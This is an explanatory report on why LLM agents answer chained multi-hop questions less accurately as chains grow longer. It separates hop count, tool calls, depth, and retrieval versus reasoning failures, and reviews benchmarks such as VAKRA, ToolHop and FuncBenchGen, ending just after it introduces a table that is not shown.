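# Why LLM agents fail more often on questions that need more chained lookups

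## What a hop is and how an agent answers a chained question

Multi-hop question answering is the task of answering questions that need more than one lookup, where the result of one lookup supplies the terms of the next. One example is the question of which weekday the inventor of the Richard Hornsby & Sons oil engine was born on. An agent must first find the inventor, Herbert Akroyd Stuart, then find his birth date, 28 January 1864, and then work out the weekday, Thursday. Each of these steps is a hop, meaning one lookup or inference that the question requires. The name and the date are intermediate answers, because each is the result of one hop and the input to the next. *ToolHop* (Ye, Du and colleagues, 2025), a set of test questions with purpose-built tools, splits the oil-engine question into these three hops.

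Researchers use chained questions to test agents. An agent is a large language model (a program trained to predict text) that works in a loop, calling tools, reading what they return and deciding what to do next. Agents usually get fewer questions right as the chain grows, partly because a longer chain has more steps that can fail. It is harder to say how much of the drop this explains, and whether the rest comes from the search tools, the models or the way people wrote the questions. Answering that requires first separating several quantities and kinds of failure that published results often combine.

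### The loop

Most tests of agents on chained questions use some version of the loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, introduced under a name that joins "reasoning" and "acting". In each round the model writes a thought and then an action, usually a tool call: one request to a search engine, database, function or other program. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, runs the call and adds the tool's output, the observation, to the text. The model then receives the whole text again and writes the next thought. In symbols, the model's context at step *t* is

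c_t = (q, τ_1, a_1, o_1, …, τ_(t−1), a_(t−1), o_(t−1)),

where q is the question and each τ, a and o is a thought, an action and an observation. From c_t the model produces τ_t and a_t, and the tool returns o_t. A thought changes nothing outside the text. Its only use is that the model can read it in later rounds. The loop stops when the action is a final answer or when the harness reaches a limit.

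The tools and limits vary widely between studies. Yao and colleagues gave their model three actions. It could search Wikipedia by page name, find a string within a page, or give an answer. A search returned the first five sentences of the page with that exact name, or five similar names if no such page existed. On one set of questions, they stopped the model after seven steps. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) allowed 128 turns and used a search tool that returned five excerpts at a time from about 100,000 documents. *VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) ran every model in the same loop so that differences in score would reflect the models rather than the surrounding software.

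The agent carries forward only what is in its context. The name Akroyd Stuart reaches the second hop because a tool put it into the context and the model copied it into the next call.

### The oil-engine question, hop by hop

Suppose the agent has three tools. One finds an inventor from the names of a company and an invention, one returns facts about a named person, and one converts dates to weekdays.

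| Hop | Decide | Ask | Read | Carry forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor | The question depends on a person it does not name, so the name comes first | Inventor tool: "Richard Hornsby & Sons", "oil engine" | Herbert Akroyd Stuart | The name, as that of the person whose birth date matters |
| Birth date | The name is now enough to find the date | Biography tool: birth date of Herbert Akroyd Stuart | 28 January 1864 | The full date, including the year |
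| Weekday | The date is now enough to find the weekday | Calendar tool: 28 January 1864 | Thursday | The final answer |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes planning, which is choosing the steps and their order, from execution, which is carrying them out. The "decide" column is planning and the other three are execution. An agent can go wrong in either: it can look up the year the firm began, which isn't needed to answer the question, or it can choose the right lookup but copy 1864 as 1846.

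An agent could easily make a mistake in the first hop by taking Richard Hornsby, the firm's founder, for the inventor, because the question names him. The biography tool would then return Hornsby's birth date, 4 June 1790, the calendar tool would correctly convert it to a Friday, and the agent would answer "Friday". No tool would report an error, and the second and third hops would have handled their input correctly.

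An agent can sometimes correct a mistake of this kind. Hornsby died in January 1864, and Akroyd Stuart had the idea for his engine in 1885, so an agent that reads both facts has reason to recheck the first hop. The agent can also reach the right answer by chance, since a wrong date falls on a Thursday about one time in seven. A test that scores only the final answer would then count the attempt as a success despite the mistake.

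### Hops, calls, depth and turns

An agent might send two differently worded inventor lookups at the same time, then look up the birth date in two sources at the same time, then make one calendar call, and then answer. The question has a hop count and dependency depth of three, but the agent made five tool calls and took four conversation turns. A paper could report any of these numbers as the "length" of the task.

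Hop count is the smallest number of hops needed to answer the question. It depends on the question and the sources the agent can reach, not on how many calls a particular agent makes. In an encyclopedia, for example, a search for the Hornsby oil engine may lead directly to Akroyd Stuart's biography, which gives his birth date in its first line, so one lookup is enough where two would otherwise be needed. Researchers call such a route a shortcut. If the people who wrote the question overlooked it, their hop count is too high.

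The number of tool calls depends on how the agent carries out a particular run. Agents repeat searches, check facts twice and follow false leads. They also skip calls, for instance by working out a weekday without the calendar tool. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 11.5 calls on the tasks it solved when ten were required. Grouping runs by the number of calls made would therefore mix the difficulty of the question with the agent's tendency to make unnecessary calls.

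Dependency depth is the length of the longest sequence of calls in which each needs the output of the one before. Two questions that take the same number of calls can have different depths. For example, an agent with a tool for comparing dates also needs three calls to answer whether Herbert Akroyd Stuart was born before Richard Hornsby died. The first two calls look up the dates and don't depend on each other, and the third compares them, so the depth is two. (The answer is no, because Hornsby died on 6 January 1864, twenty-two days before Akroyd Stuart was born.)

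```
Chain: 3 calls, depth 3

  inventor ──> birth date ──> weekday


Branching graph: 3 calls, depth 2

  Akroyd Stuart's birth date ──┐
                               ├──> compare the dates
  Hornsby's date of death ─────┘
```

Maekawa and colleagues build larger versions of both shapes from artificial functions. Ten required calls can form a star, in which nine independent calls feed the tenth, or a path, in which each call feeds the next. They measure depth as the number of links in the longest chain of calls, which is 1 for the star and 9 for the path. Counting the calls in that chain instead gives 2 and 10. Anyone comparing depths across papers has to check which count each paper uses.

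One call can also depend on another in different ways. Naik and colleagues distinguish nested calls, where one call's output goes directly into the next as an argument, from multi-hop questions in general, where an earlier result may only help the agent decide which person a name refers to or which tool to choose. This report counts either kind of dependence as a hop.

A conversation turn is one message from the model together with the replies to it. One message can contain several calls, so an agent can make more calls than it takes turns. Liu and Zhu ran six agents on the same questions with the same search tool. Among them, gpt-oss-120b made 1.6 times as many searches as GLM 5.1 but took three times as many turns that contained a search (31.8 against 10.6), because GLM 5.1 sent nearly two queries at a time. GLM 5.1 was also more accurate, so a high turn count does not indicate deeper research.

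The agent can safely request both dates at once in the branching graph, but sending all the calls in a chain together forces it to invent inputs. Ye and colleagues report a run in which the model Qwen2.5-32B had to find the birth year of a man who had conducted an experiment with the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, reverse its digits and subtract three. The model sent every call in one turn. It used von Braun's own birth year, 1912, instead of the unknown man's and answered 2188, although both lookup tools had found nothing.

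### Missing evidence, retrieval failure and reasoning failure

Suppose the agent searches a collection of documents instead of using the inventor and biography tools. The gold evidence for a question is the set of passages or tool outputs that the benchmark's creators marked as needed for the answer. For the oil-engine question, it would include a passage that names Akroyd Stuart as the engine's inventor and a passage that gives his birth date.

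Missing evidence is gold evidence that never reaches the agent's context, for whatever reason. For example, if the agent settles on Hornsby and searches only for Hornsby's birth date, the passage with Akroyd Stuart's birth date is missing evidence.

A retrieval failure is the narrower case in which the evidence is missing because no query the agent could have made would have returned it. This would happen if the collection contained no passage with Akroyd Stuart's birth date, or if the search engine ranked such a passage too low to appear however the agent worded its query.

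In a reasoning failure, the agent searched for the wrong thing, stopped too early or misused evidence it had. For example, an agent with all the gold evidence in its context might open Akroyd Stuart's biography, copy the date of his death, 19 February 1927, and answer "Saturday". The search for Hornsby's birthday is also a reasoning failure if a query with the right name would have retrieved the right passage. Missing evidence can therefore result from either kind of failure.

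*Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is built on this distinction and calls the two causes of a missing passage "unreachable" and "unasked". Its example closely resembles the Hornsby mistake. An agent asked who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper, may settle on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and use its remaining searches on Nell's marriage. It then never retrieves the passages about the publisher, Frederick Douglass, and his wife, although they are in the collection. The paper also points out that a single successful query shows that a passage was reachable, but no number of unsuccessful ones shows that it was not.

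Papers often use "retrieval failure" and similar labels more loosely, for any wrong answer in which a required passage is absent from the trace, the full record of the agent's run. Liu and Zhu apply "retrieval gap" to every wrong answer for which the agent retrieved no gold document, and argue that the agents' queries are mostly at fault. All six of their agents used the same search tool, yet the share of gold documents they found ranged from 52.0% to 78.7%. This is good evidence that queries account for the differences between agents, but it does not show that a better query could have found any particular missing document. The loose usage goes back at least to Yao and colleagues, whose category "search result error" covers every search that returned nothing useful. Their search tool needed exact page names, so a badly chosen name and a page that did not exist would both have counted as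 search result errors.

### From reading tests to tools

Multi-hop question sets began as reading tests. HotpotQA (Yang et al., 2018) asks questions that require two or more Wikipedia passages. In the standard form of such tests, including the later MuSiQue, a system received the passages with the question and only had to connect them. Ofir Press and co-authors (2022) tested models without any passages. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick's *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), Press's team gave GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and the models consistently failed on questions whose separate hops they could answer. Press's team defined the compositionality gap as the share of combined questions a model gets wrong, out of those for which it answers every hop correctly. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024)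 cites an earlier finding that single-hop accuracy rose faster with model size than multi-hop accuracy, so the gap did not shrink.

Later measurements show more benefit from model size, though the gap persists. On four tasks, Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a model of the same generation that reasons at length before it answers. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-hop chains. Each model correctly answered at least 19 of the 20 questions for each hop, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions in their first phrasing. The typical error was to stop one hop short and give "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country, which is like answering the oil-engine question with "28 January 1864".

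With tools, the model no longer has to know the facts, and the intermediate answer appears in the text, where the model can read it. Without tools or written reasoning, the model must form that answer internally and then use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises studies that found models often form the answer but fail to use it. But an agent with tools has to find the facts. Yao and colleagues withheld HotpotQA's supporting paragraphs and let PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, search for them. Its accuracy was similar with the search loop (27.4%) and when it reasoned in writing without tools (29.4%).

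The reasons for failure changed greatly when the model had tools. Yao and colleagues labelled a sample of failed runs by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of those with tools. Reasoning errors rose from 16% to 47% of failures, and fruitless searches, which are possible only with tools, made up another 23%. The reasoning errors included a pattern seen only with tools, in which the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions and never worked out what to do next.

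## How far accuracy falls in tests with realistic tools

VAKRA, a benchmark from IBM, tests agents on tools that resemble a company's internal software. Naik and colleagues turned a public collection of databases into more than 8,000 working functions in 62 subject areas, from ice hockey to student loans. The simplest tasks need only one call, but the agent has to pick the right function from an average of 116. The multi-hop tasks need a chain of calls, and another group of tasks adds document searches. The models got no hint of how many hops a question needed.

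An evaluation program re-runs each of the agent's tool calls and checks whether the outputs together contain everything in the reference outputs. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, judges unclear cases. If the calls pass, the same model checks that the final answer is correct and based on what the tools returned. An agent can therefore pass with different calls from those the benchmark's creators had in mind, but not by guessing the answer. In the oil-engine example, an agent that looked up the wrong man and still arrived at "Thursday" would fail, because Akroyd Stuart's birth date would be missing from its tool outputs.

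### The scores

| Model | Single call | Multi-hop | With documents | Multi-hop score as a share of single-call score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 26.0% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.3% | 36.9% | 16.7% | 61% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50.5% | 25.1% | 15.5% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.5% | 38.1% | 17.3% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.2% | 13.2% | 13.7% | 27% |
| GLM 5.1 | 47.5% | 32.7% | 14.5% | 69% |
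| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.7% | 30.0% | 16.6% | 64% |

Every model scored lower on multi-hop tasks than on single calls, but the size of the drop varied widely. Single-call accuracy is a poor predictor of multi-hop accuracy. Four models in the table (gpt-oss-120b, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 and GLM 5.1) are within three points of each other on single calls, but their multi-hop scores range from 13% to 38%.

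The two columns use different questions, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the extra hops alone. Naik and colleagues built the multi-hop tasks from database questions that they could link to one another, and used the remaining questions as single-call tasks. The single-call tasks cover 17 subject areas, while the multi-hop tasks cover 38. A language model wrote the joined questions, and three annotators who checked 60 of them rated 87% as high quality. Some of the rest may be ambiguous or unanswerable, which would lower every model's multi-hop score for reasons unrelated to the number of hops.

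### How long the chains are

On the multi-hop tasks, Naik and colleagues report that every model except GPT-5.5 lost over 50% of its accuracy as chains grew longer. This must mean 50% of the starting accuracy, not 50 percentage points, since several models had barely 50 points to lose. They chart the accuracy at each hop count but give no table of figures. *Inside VAKRA* (2026), an earlier blog post about the benchmark, describes the same pattern in a smaller group of models, which all did best on one-hop questions, worse on two-hop questions, and worst on those with three or more hops.

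Descriptions of the benchmark differ on how long the chains are. IBM's *Introducing VAKRA* gives a range of three to seven dependent calls, *Inside VAKRA* gives one to five, the paper by Naik and colleagues gives two to five, and their code repository gives one to three.

VAKRA is mainly a test of two-hop questions. Its 869 multi-hop test questions need 2.04 calls on average and five at most. If every question needed at least two calls, fewer than 40 could need three or more, because a larger number would push the average up. The paper's analysis of how agents pass a value from one call to the next covers only 790 questions, perhaps because the other 79 need a single call. In that case, just under 120 questions could need three or more. At most about one question in seven is therefore a long chain, and the drop of half or more in most models' accuracy was measured on those few questions.

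Other VAKRA tasks need more calls but aren't harder. In the "business intelligence" tasks, the agent uses general operations such as filtering and sorting, and needs about four calls per question. GPT-5.5 scored 51.0% and 50.0% on the two versions of these tasks, close to its 52.4% on multi-hop questions, which need half as many calls. Qwen3.5-397B scored 42.3% and 47.8%, well above its 30.0% on multi-hop questions and about the same as its score on single-call questions.

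An example in *Inside VAKRA* suggests a reason. The agent must find the football team with a build-up play speed of 31, a dribbling score of 53 and a passing score of 32. It loads a table, filters it three times and reads off the name, FC Barcelona. Each call depends on the one before, but the agent only has to pass on the label of the filtered table, and all three numbers are in the question. In a multi-hop question, the agent must read an intermediate answer, understand what it refers to and use it to choose the next function. That seems harder, though the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

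### Why document searches lower the score further

The tasks with documents need only 1.34 calls on average, yet almost every model scored far lower on them than on the multi-hop tasks. Some of these tasks include a policy, a written rule about which sources the agent may use, and an agent that breaks the rule fails even if its answer is correct. GPT-5.5 scored 4.9% on questions it should have declined because a policy made them unanswerable. Even on questions with no policy, it scored 31.9%, about 20 points below its multi-hop score, so the policies explain only part of the gap.

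These tasks differ from the multi-hop tasks in several other ways. Many questions come at the end of a conversation, so the agent has to work out what the user is referring to. The benchmark also counts a question twice in the score if it needs both functions and documents. Most importantly, a document search returns passages of text, and the agent has to extract a name or value from them in the form the next function accepts.

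One model, gpt-oss-120b, did poorly even on short questions because they looked easy. When a question needed a single document search, it tended to answer from memory, which the scoring does not accept. It did search when a question appeared to need several hops.

### Where the errors fell

On single-call tasks, Naik and colleagues recorded how many attempts were still correct after each stage. GPT-5.5 picked the right function 92.8% of the time, called it with the right values 81.8% of the time, and gave a correct answer 70.4% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash also made a fully correct call 81.8% of the time but answered correctly only 60.3% of the time, so the ten-point difference between the two models arose entirely after the tool returned its output. Most errors at this last stage were statements that the output did not support, and the rest came from misreading a long output or cutting it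 short.

In a chain, the agent has to read an output correctly at every hop, and mistakes there affect the next call. In their appendix, Naik and colleagues report how often each model took the right value from one hop and used it in the next. On 790 multi-hop questions, GPT-5.5 failed to do this 40% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 44%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 45% and Gemini 3 Flash 46%. On 58 questions where a document search came before the function call, the same models failed 72%, 71%, 78% and 67% of the time. In the main text, Naik and colleagues write that large models made about 40–45% of their multi-hop errors in extracting an answer from tool outputs, and 70–75% when a document search came first. Those ranges are so close to the failure rates in the appendix that they are probably shares of all questions, not shares of errors.

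On that reading, passing on the intermediate answer is an even larger problem. GPT-5.5 failed to pass on the right value in 317 multi-hop questions and answered about 414 incorrectly. If each of those 317 failures led to a wrong answer, they account for roughly three-quarters of its wrong answers. In some of these cases, the first call was presumably wrong, so the agent had no right value to pass on.

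The weaker models often stopped too early. Llama 3.3 averaged 1.13 calls on multi-hop questions, so it can rarely have attempted a second hop, and gpt-oss-120b averaged 1.90. GPT-5.5 averaged 5.19, more than twice the number required. More calls did not guarantee a better result, since Gemini 3 Flash averaged 8.15 and scored 15 points below GPT-5.5.

### ToolHop and the effect of the loop

The older ToolHop benchmark (Ye et al., January 2025) has 995 questions with longer chains, of three to seven hops. The best of the 14 models tested, GPT-4o, answered 49.04% correctly when it had to use the tools and 23.12% without them.

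ToolHop's tools are much simpler than VAKRA's. A language model wrote a small function for each hop, with the expected answer stored inside it. For example, one function for looking up album release dates contains a single album. Each question also comes with exactly one tool per hop and no distractors, so an agent can roughly tell the steps from the list of tools.

Ye and colleagues do not split their results by hop count, so ToolHop doesn't show how accuracy changes with chain length. It also has few long chains. Of its 995 questions, 781 have three or four hops and only 78 have six or seven. ToolHop is now mainly useful for showing how much a score depends on how the model calls its tools.

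Sending several calls at once hurt accuracy in particular. Qwen2.5-32B did this on 75% of questions and scored 25.0%, while the larger Qwen2.5-72B did it on 4% and scored 45.4%. Model size probably doesn't explain the gap, because when Ye and colleagues ran both models in ReAct, a loop of written thoughts and calls, the smaller one scored 48.0% and the larger one 48.4%.

The same loop raised Llama 3.1 70B from 12.8% to 57.8%, well above GPT-4o's headline score of 49%. With its built-in tool-calling method, the Llama model could not write out its reasoning and make a call in the same message, so it called tools without working out what it needed. The loop also raised GPT-4o to 54.2%. The headline score therefore understates what models of that time could do on these questions.

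Detailed error messages also helped. On questions where GPT-4o made a faulty call, it reached the right answer 47.9% of the time when the tool explained the mistake, for instance by naming a missing input, but only 24.5% of the time when the tool just reported that the call had failed. GPT-4o made faulty calls on fewer than one question in ten, so this difference amounts to about two points of its overall score. The effect could be larger for models that make faulty calls more often.

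### Models of late 2026

In at least one test, newer models answer two-hop questions almost perfectly but are less accurate on longer ones. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) gave six models a folder of invented financial documents, such as credit memos, committee minutes and investment rules, and command-line tools for searching and reading them. One question asks who wrote the memo that a committee relied on at its July meeting. Each model answered 41 questions three times in two conditions. The folder held only the documents needed for the answer in the "clean" condition, and many irrelevant ones as well in the "buried" condition.

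The table gives accuracy in the clean condition, then in the buried condition. The "all six" row pools the models' answers.

| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100% / 100% | 92.6% / 77.8% | 76.5% / 74.5% | 66.7% / 66.7% |
| Fable 5 | 100% / 100% | 96.3% / 81.5% | 90.2% / 68.0% | 66.7% / 71.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100% / 95.8% | 96.3% / 88.9% | 82.3% / 74.5% | 85.7% / 66.7% |
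| Qwen3.8-Max | 100% / 95.8% | 96.3% / 85.2% | 84.3% / 66.7% | 66.7% / 52.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 100% / 91.7% | 88.9% / 70.4% | 88.0% / 66.7% | 57.1% / 38.1% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 100% / 100% | 84.6% / 74.1% | 85.4% / 72.5% | 55.0% / 47.6% |
| All six | 100% / 97% | 93% / 80% | 84% / 70% | 66% / 57% |
| Number of questions | 8 | 9 | 17 | 7 |

Most of the drop in accuracy remains even without irrelevant documents. Between two and five hops, pooled accuracy falls by 34 points without them (the clean condition) and by 40 points with them (the buried condition). Irrelevant documents lower accuracy by 13 or 14 points on three- and four-hop questions, but by only nine points on five-hop questions.

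These figures are rough, especially at five hops, where there are only seven questions and missing one in all three runs lowers a model's score by 14 points. The hop counts are also uncertain, because Sánchez assigned them when designing the questions and did not check that every hop is necessary. An appendix lists the chain for each question, inferred from its wording, and one question labelled as five hops has only two steps.

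An audit found that the grading program had rejected correct answers in an unexpected form, such as a date in a different format. Accepting equivalent forms would turn 46 of the 282 wrong answers into right ones. Sánchez also found two faulty questions. If these problems are more common among the longer questions, the true fall in accuracy is smaller than the table shows. Some models also reached a search limit and had to answer with what they had found, as Fable 5 did in 55% of its buried runs.

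The two-hop scores were near-perfect, while GPT-5.5 scored 52.4% on VAKRA, where most questions also have about two hops. These results are consistent with the problem having moved to longer chains, but they do not establish it. Sánchez tested no older models, which might also have done well on these two-hop questions. VAKRA is also harder in other ways, since the agent must choose among many functions and loses credit if its calls did not produce the evidence. Measuring how far the fall in accuracy has shrunk would require running old and new models on the same questions and splitting the results by hop count.

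Newer models can still lose accuracy between one hop and two. In a separate quiz by Sánchez, models had to read values from pictures of charts and tables. Five of the six models answered all the one-hop questions correctly and between 91% and 96% of the two-hop ones. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored lower on one-hop questions (68%) than on two-hop ones (93%), so something other than the number of hops must have made the one-hop questions hard for it.

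*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a larger test from the same month, measures how often agents find all the evidence they need. It gave 19 models a research paper and a multiple-choice question, and they had to follow citations to one or two other papers that held the answer. All 19 found the complete evidence less often when it was spread over two papers. Gemini 3 Pro opened the right paper on 87% of the one-paper questions and both right papers on 75% of the two-paper questions. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 81% and 64%.

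For the strongest models, adding a second paper made the evidence harder to find but barely harder to use. When Gemini 3 Pro had opened everything it needed, it answered 96% of the one-paper questions correctly and 97% of the two-paper ones. Some weaker models had trouble with both steps. Under the same condition, MiniMax M2.7's accuracy fell from 64% to 47%. The comparison may slightly understate how much harder it is to use evidence from two papers, because the two-paper questions on which an agent finds everything are probably the easier ones.

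A question that needs two papers also may not need two hops, since an agent may be able to find each paper without the other. Reading the second paper uses part of a fixed budget. Park and colleagues gave each agent 30 points for tool calls and deducted five for each section it read, so an agent could read at most six sections. Few runs used all their points. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 codex more often stopped searching with points left. In 34–44% of their failures on two-paper questions, they answered before opening both papers.

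## Whether the length or the shape of the chain does the damage

In a simple chain, each extra hop adds one call and makes the chain one call deeper. Scores grouped by hop count therefore can't show whether agents struggle with the number of calls or with how the calls depend on one another. Most tests have this problem. In *The Amazing Agent Race*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined six benchmarks, including ToolHop, and found that 55% to 100% of the tasks in each were simple chains. To separate length from shape, researchers need tasks that require the same number of calls but connect them differently. Maekawa and colleagues at Megagon Labs wrote FuncBenchGen, a program that generates such tasks.

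### A hidden graph of invented functions

In each FuncBenchGen task, the agent gets some variables with known values and a list of functions, and has to call functions to find the value of a named target variable. The names are random and every value is a random three-digit number, so no model can have learned the answer in training.

The program first draws a graph of the required functions, with an arrow from one function to another if the second needs the first one's output. It starts with a single chain of the chosen depth and then attaches more functions that feed into the existing ones, until it reaches the chosen number. The agent never sees this graph. It has to work out the connections from the function descriptions, which give each input and output a type and a subtype, as in this example from the paper's appendix:

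| Function | Takes | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| func_yep | type_uxe, subtype_muw | type_beo, subtype_dej |
| func_ayj | type_beo, subtype_dej | type_wdc, subtype_uqq |

Suppose the agent knows that the input of func_yep is 731, and it needs the output of func_ayj. The matching type and subtype show that func_ayj takes what func_yep returns. The agent should call func_yep with 731, receive a number such as 402, and call func_ayj with 402. If it calls func_ayj with 731 instead, the function returns a random number without an error message.

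The program can also add distractors, which are functions the agent doesn't need. A connected distractor takes the output of a required function as its input, so it looks like a possible next step. A disconnected distractor has no link to the required functions.

The tools always return the right value for the right input, and the descriptions contain everything the agent needs to work out the order of the calls. Retrieval therefore cannot fail, so any errors must come from the agent's reasoning.

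### Depth and size

Maekawa and colleagues tested seven models on tasks that required 5, 10 or 20 calls, at depths from 1 up to the maximum for each size and with up to 40 distractors. Depth is the number of links in the longest chain. The table gives success rates for two of the models.

| Required calls | Average depth | GPT-5, all tasks | GPT-5, no distractors | Gemini 2.5 Pro, all tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no distractors |
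|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 72.5% | 80.0% | 46.5% | 65.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 38.2% | 28.9% | 14.4% | 20.0% |
| 20 | 10 | 15.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |

Both models' success rates fell steeply as the number of calls grew, with or without distractors. GPT-5's overall rates are equivalent to about 94% success per call on the shortest tasks and 91% on the others. But average depth doubled each time the number of calls did, so these rates combine the effects of length and depth.

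Comparing tasks with the same number of calls separates the effect of shape from that of length. On tasks requiring ten calls, GPT-5 succeeded nearly 90% of the time at depth 1, where nine independent calls feed the tenth, but under 30% of the time at depths 4 to 8. It succeeded more often on the ten-call tasks at depth 1 than on the average five-call task.

The number of calls matters too. At depth 9, GPT-5 solved some of the tasks that required 10 calls but none of those that required 40.

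Depth alone doesn't explain the results either. With ten calls, the maximum depth is 9, where the functions form a single chain. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 did slightly better at depths 8 and 9 than at depths 5 to 7, where the graph has more branches, but GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. The improvement is uncertain because each model attempted only about 50 tasks at each depth, which leaves a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on a success rate of 30%. But there is no sign that a pure chain is the hardest arrangement of ten calls.

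### What else changes with depth

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) defines the breadth of a task as the number of calls divided by the depth, so making a task deeper without changing the number of calls also makes it narrower.

Depth also limits the orders in which an agent can make its calls. Anand, Wang and Du (2026), in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, counted the orders that work for tasks with eight operations. All 40,320 possible orders work if no operation depends on another, but only one works if the operations form a single chain. A program that picks the order for that chain at random would succeed on average once in 40,320 attempts.

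Tasks of the same size and depth can still differ in difficulty. Eight operations can form four separate pairs, where one operation in each pair needs the other, or two layers of four, where each operation in the second layer needs all four in the first. The random program would succeed once in 16 attempts on the pairs and once in 70 on the layers. Anand and colleagues mostly tested simple programs, and the one small language model they tried on the full range of tasks completed none, so their results are evidence about the tasks rather than about how language models handle them.

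The same calculation applies to FuncBenchGen. At depth 1, the agent can make the first nine calls in any order, which gives 362,880 valid sequences. The only ordering mistake it can make is to call the target function too soon. In a chain of ten, only one sequence is valid. GPT-5 therefore scores high at depth 1 partly because there are fewer ways to get the order wrong.

Ordering constraints can't fully explain the difficulty, since the chain has the fewest valid orders but wasn't the hardest arrangement. A likely reason is that the agent has to keep track of more values in a branching graph. The next function in a chain usually needs the value just returned, while a branching graph makes the agent keep several values for later functions and match each one to the right input. FuncBenchGen can also add links between required functions, so that some of them need several earlier results. It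 can't do this at depth 1, because any added link would make the graph deeper.

### Connected distractors

Connected distractors lowered success rates more than disconnected ones for most models. GPT-5 did better with disconnected distractors than with none, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse. Maekawa and colleagues suggest that the extra functions may have made GPT-5 more careful, but didn't test this.

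An agent can avoid connected distractors by working backwards. It can start with the function that returns the target, check which inputs that function takes, find the functions that return those inputs, and continue until it reaches the known values. This route never leads to a distractor, because no required function takes a distractor's output. An agent that works forwards from the known values can end up calling a distractor, because after each call it sees several functions that could use the result. The harm from connected distractors suggests that the models worked forwards at least some of the time.

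Working backwards requires planning before the first call, and GPT-5 did much worse when it had little opportunity to plan. On five-call tasks with its reasoning set to the minimum, it succeeded more than half the time when there were no distractors and less than 20% of the time in every other condition.

One failed run shows how a distractor can cause an error. GPT-5 obtained a correct value from a required function in its fifth call. It then called two distractors, and in its ninth call it used the output of one of them instead of the correct value, which was still in its context.

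### What the faulty calls have in common

Maekawa and colleagues checked every call for four errors in a fixed order: calling a function that doesn't exist, giving the wrong number of inputs, using a value the agent hasn't yet obtained, and misreporting a value it has obtained. The first two were rare. Between 67% and 81% of each model's faulty calls used a value the agent hadn't yet obtained, and nearly all the rest misreported a value it had obtained. For GPT-5, the shares were 79.6% and 20.4%.

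These are shares of faulty calls, not failed tasks. GPT-5 made 6,054 faulty calls on about 1,150 tasks. One early mistake can cause several later ones, so the figures don't show which error usually came first.

Counts of faulty calls also miss runs in which the agent gave up. Gemini 2.5 Flash made only 235 faulty calls, although it failed most of its tasks, because its failed runs averaged barely more than one call. GPT-5 sometimes stopped early too. On tasks with 20 required calls and no distractors, its failed runs averaged 17.6 calls, so in many of them it must have answered without calling every required function.

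### Restating the known values

Maekawa and colleagues then changed the functions so that each one also returned a list of all the values the agent had obtained so far, including any wrong ones. Every value on the list was already in the agent's context.

With the list, GPT-5's success rate on five-call tasks rose from 62.5% (50 of 80) to 81.3% (65 of 80), halving its failures, in a test where all the distractors were connected. Most of the other models also improved, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse. The pattern was similar on ten-call tasks.

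In those cases GPT-5 had the information and the ability to make the right calls, but it lost track of what it had already found. The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes many failures on branching tasks to agents misunderstanding which calls depend on which. Such misunderstanding can't fully explain GPT-5's failures, because the list doesn't show how the functions are connected.

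The experiment doesn't show how the list helped. It may have stopped GPT-5 from using the wrong value, or made clear that a value was still missing and that another call had to come first. The remaining failures may have more to do with planning. Maekawa and colleagues didn't report the effect of the list on 20-call tasks, where GPT-5 most needed help.

### How far the results apply to other tools

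Errors are unusually hard to recover from in FuncBenchGen because a wrong input produces a believable wrong output. Many real tools return error messages that describe the problem, which helped GPT-4o recover from faulty calls in ToolHop. Meaningful data also helps an agent notice mistakes, such as an inventor who died too early, but FuncBenchGen's values are random three-digit numbers, so a wrong one doesn't stand out.

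The test also stops the agent after twice the minimum number of calls, which leaves little room for exploring. This limit probably ended few of GPT-5's longer runs, because its failed runs averaged 13.0 calls on 10-call tasks, where the limit was 20, and 23.7 calls on 20-call tasks, where the limit was 40.

All seven models date from 2025, so their success rates are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform. The code is public and generates new tasks for each test, so anyone could run the same comparison on newer models.

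### Linear and branching tasks on Wikipedia

*The Amazing Agent Race* uses more realistic tools. The agent starts from a Wikipedia page and follows clues that describe other pages without naming them. It looks up facts on those pages, enters them into tools for maps, weather or share prices, and combines the results into a single digit. Kim and colleagues call each step a stop.

The benchmark has 800 linear tasks and 600 branching ones. In a branching task, one result feeds two separate tool steps, and a later step combines their outputs. For example, the agent might find a town, look up its elevation and the number of attractions nearby, and then combine the two numbers.

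The table shows results for GPT-5.4 running in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Each cell gives the figure for linear tasks, then for branching ones.

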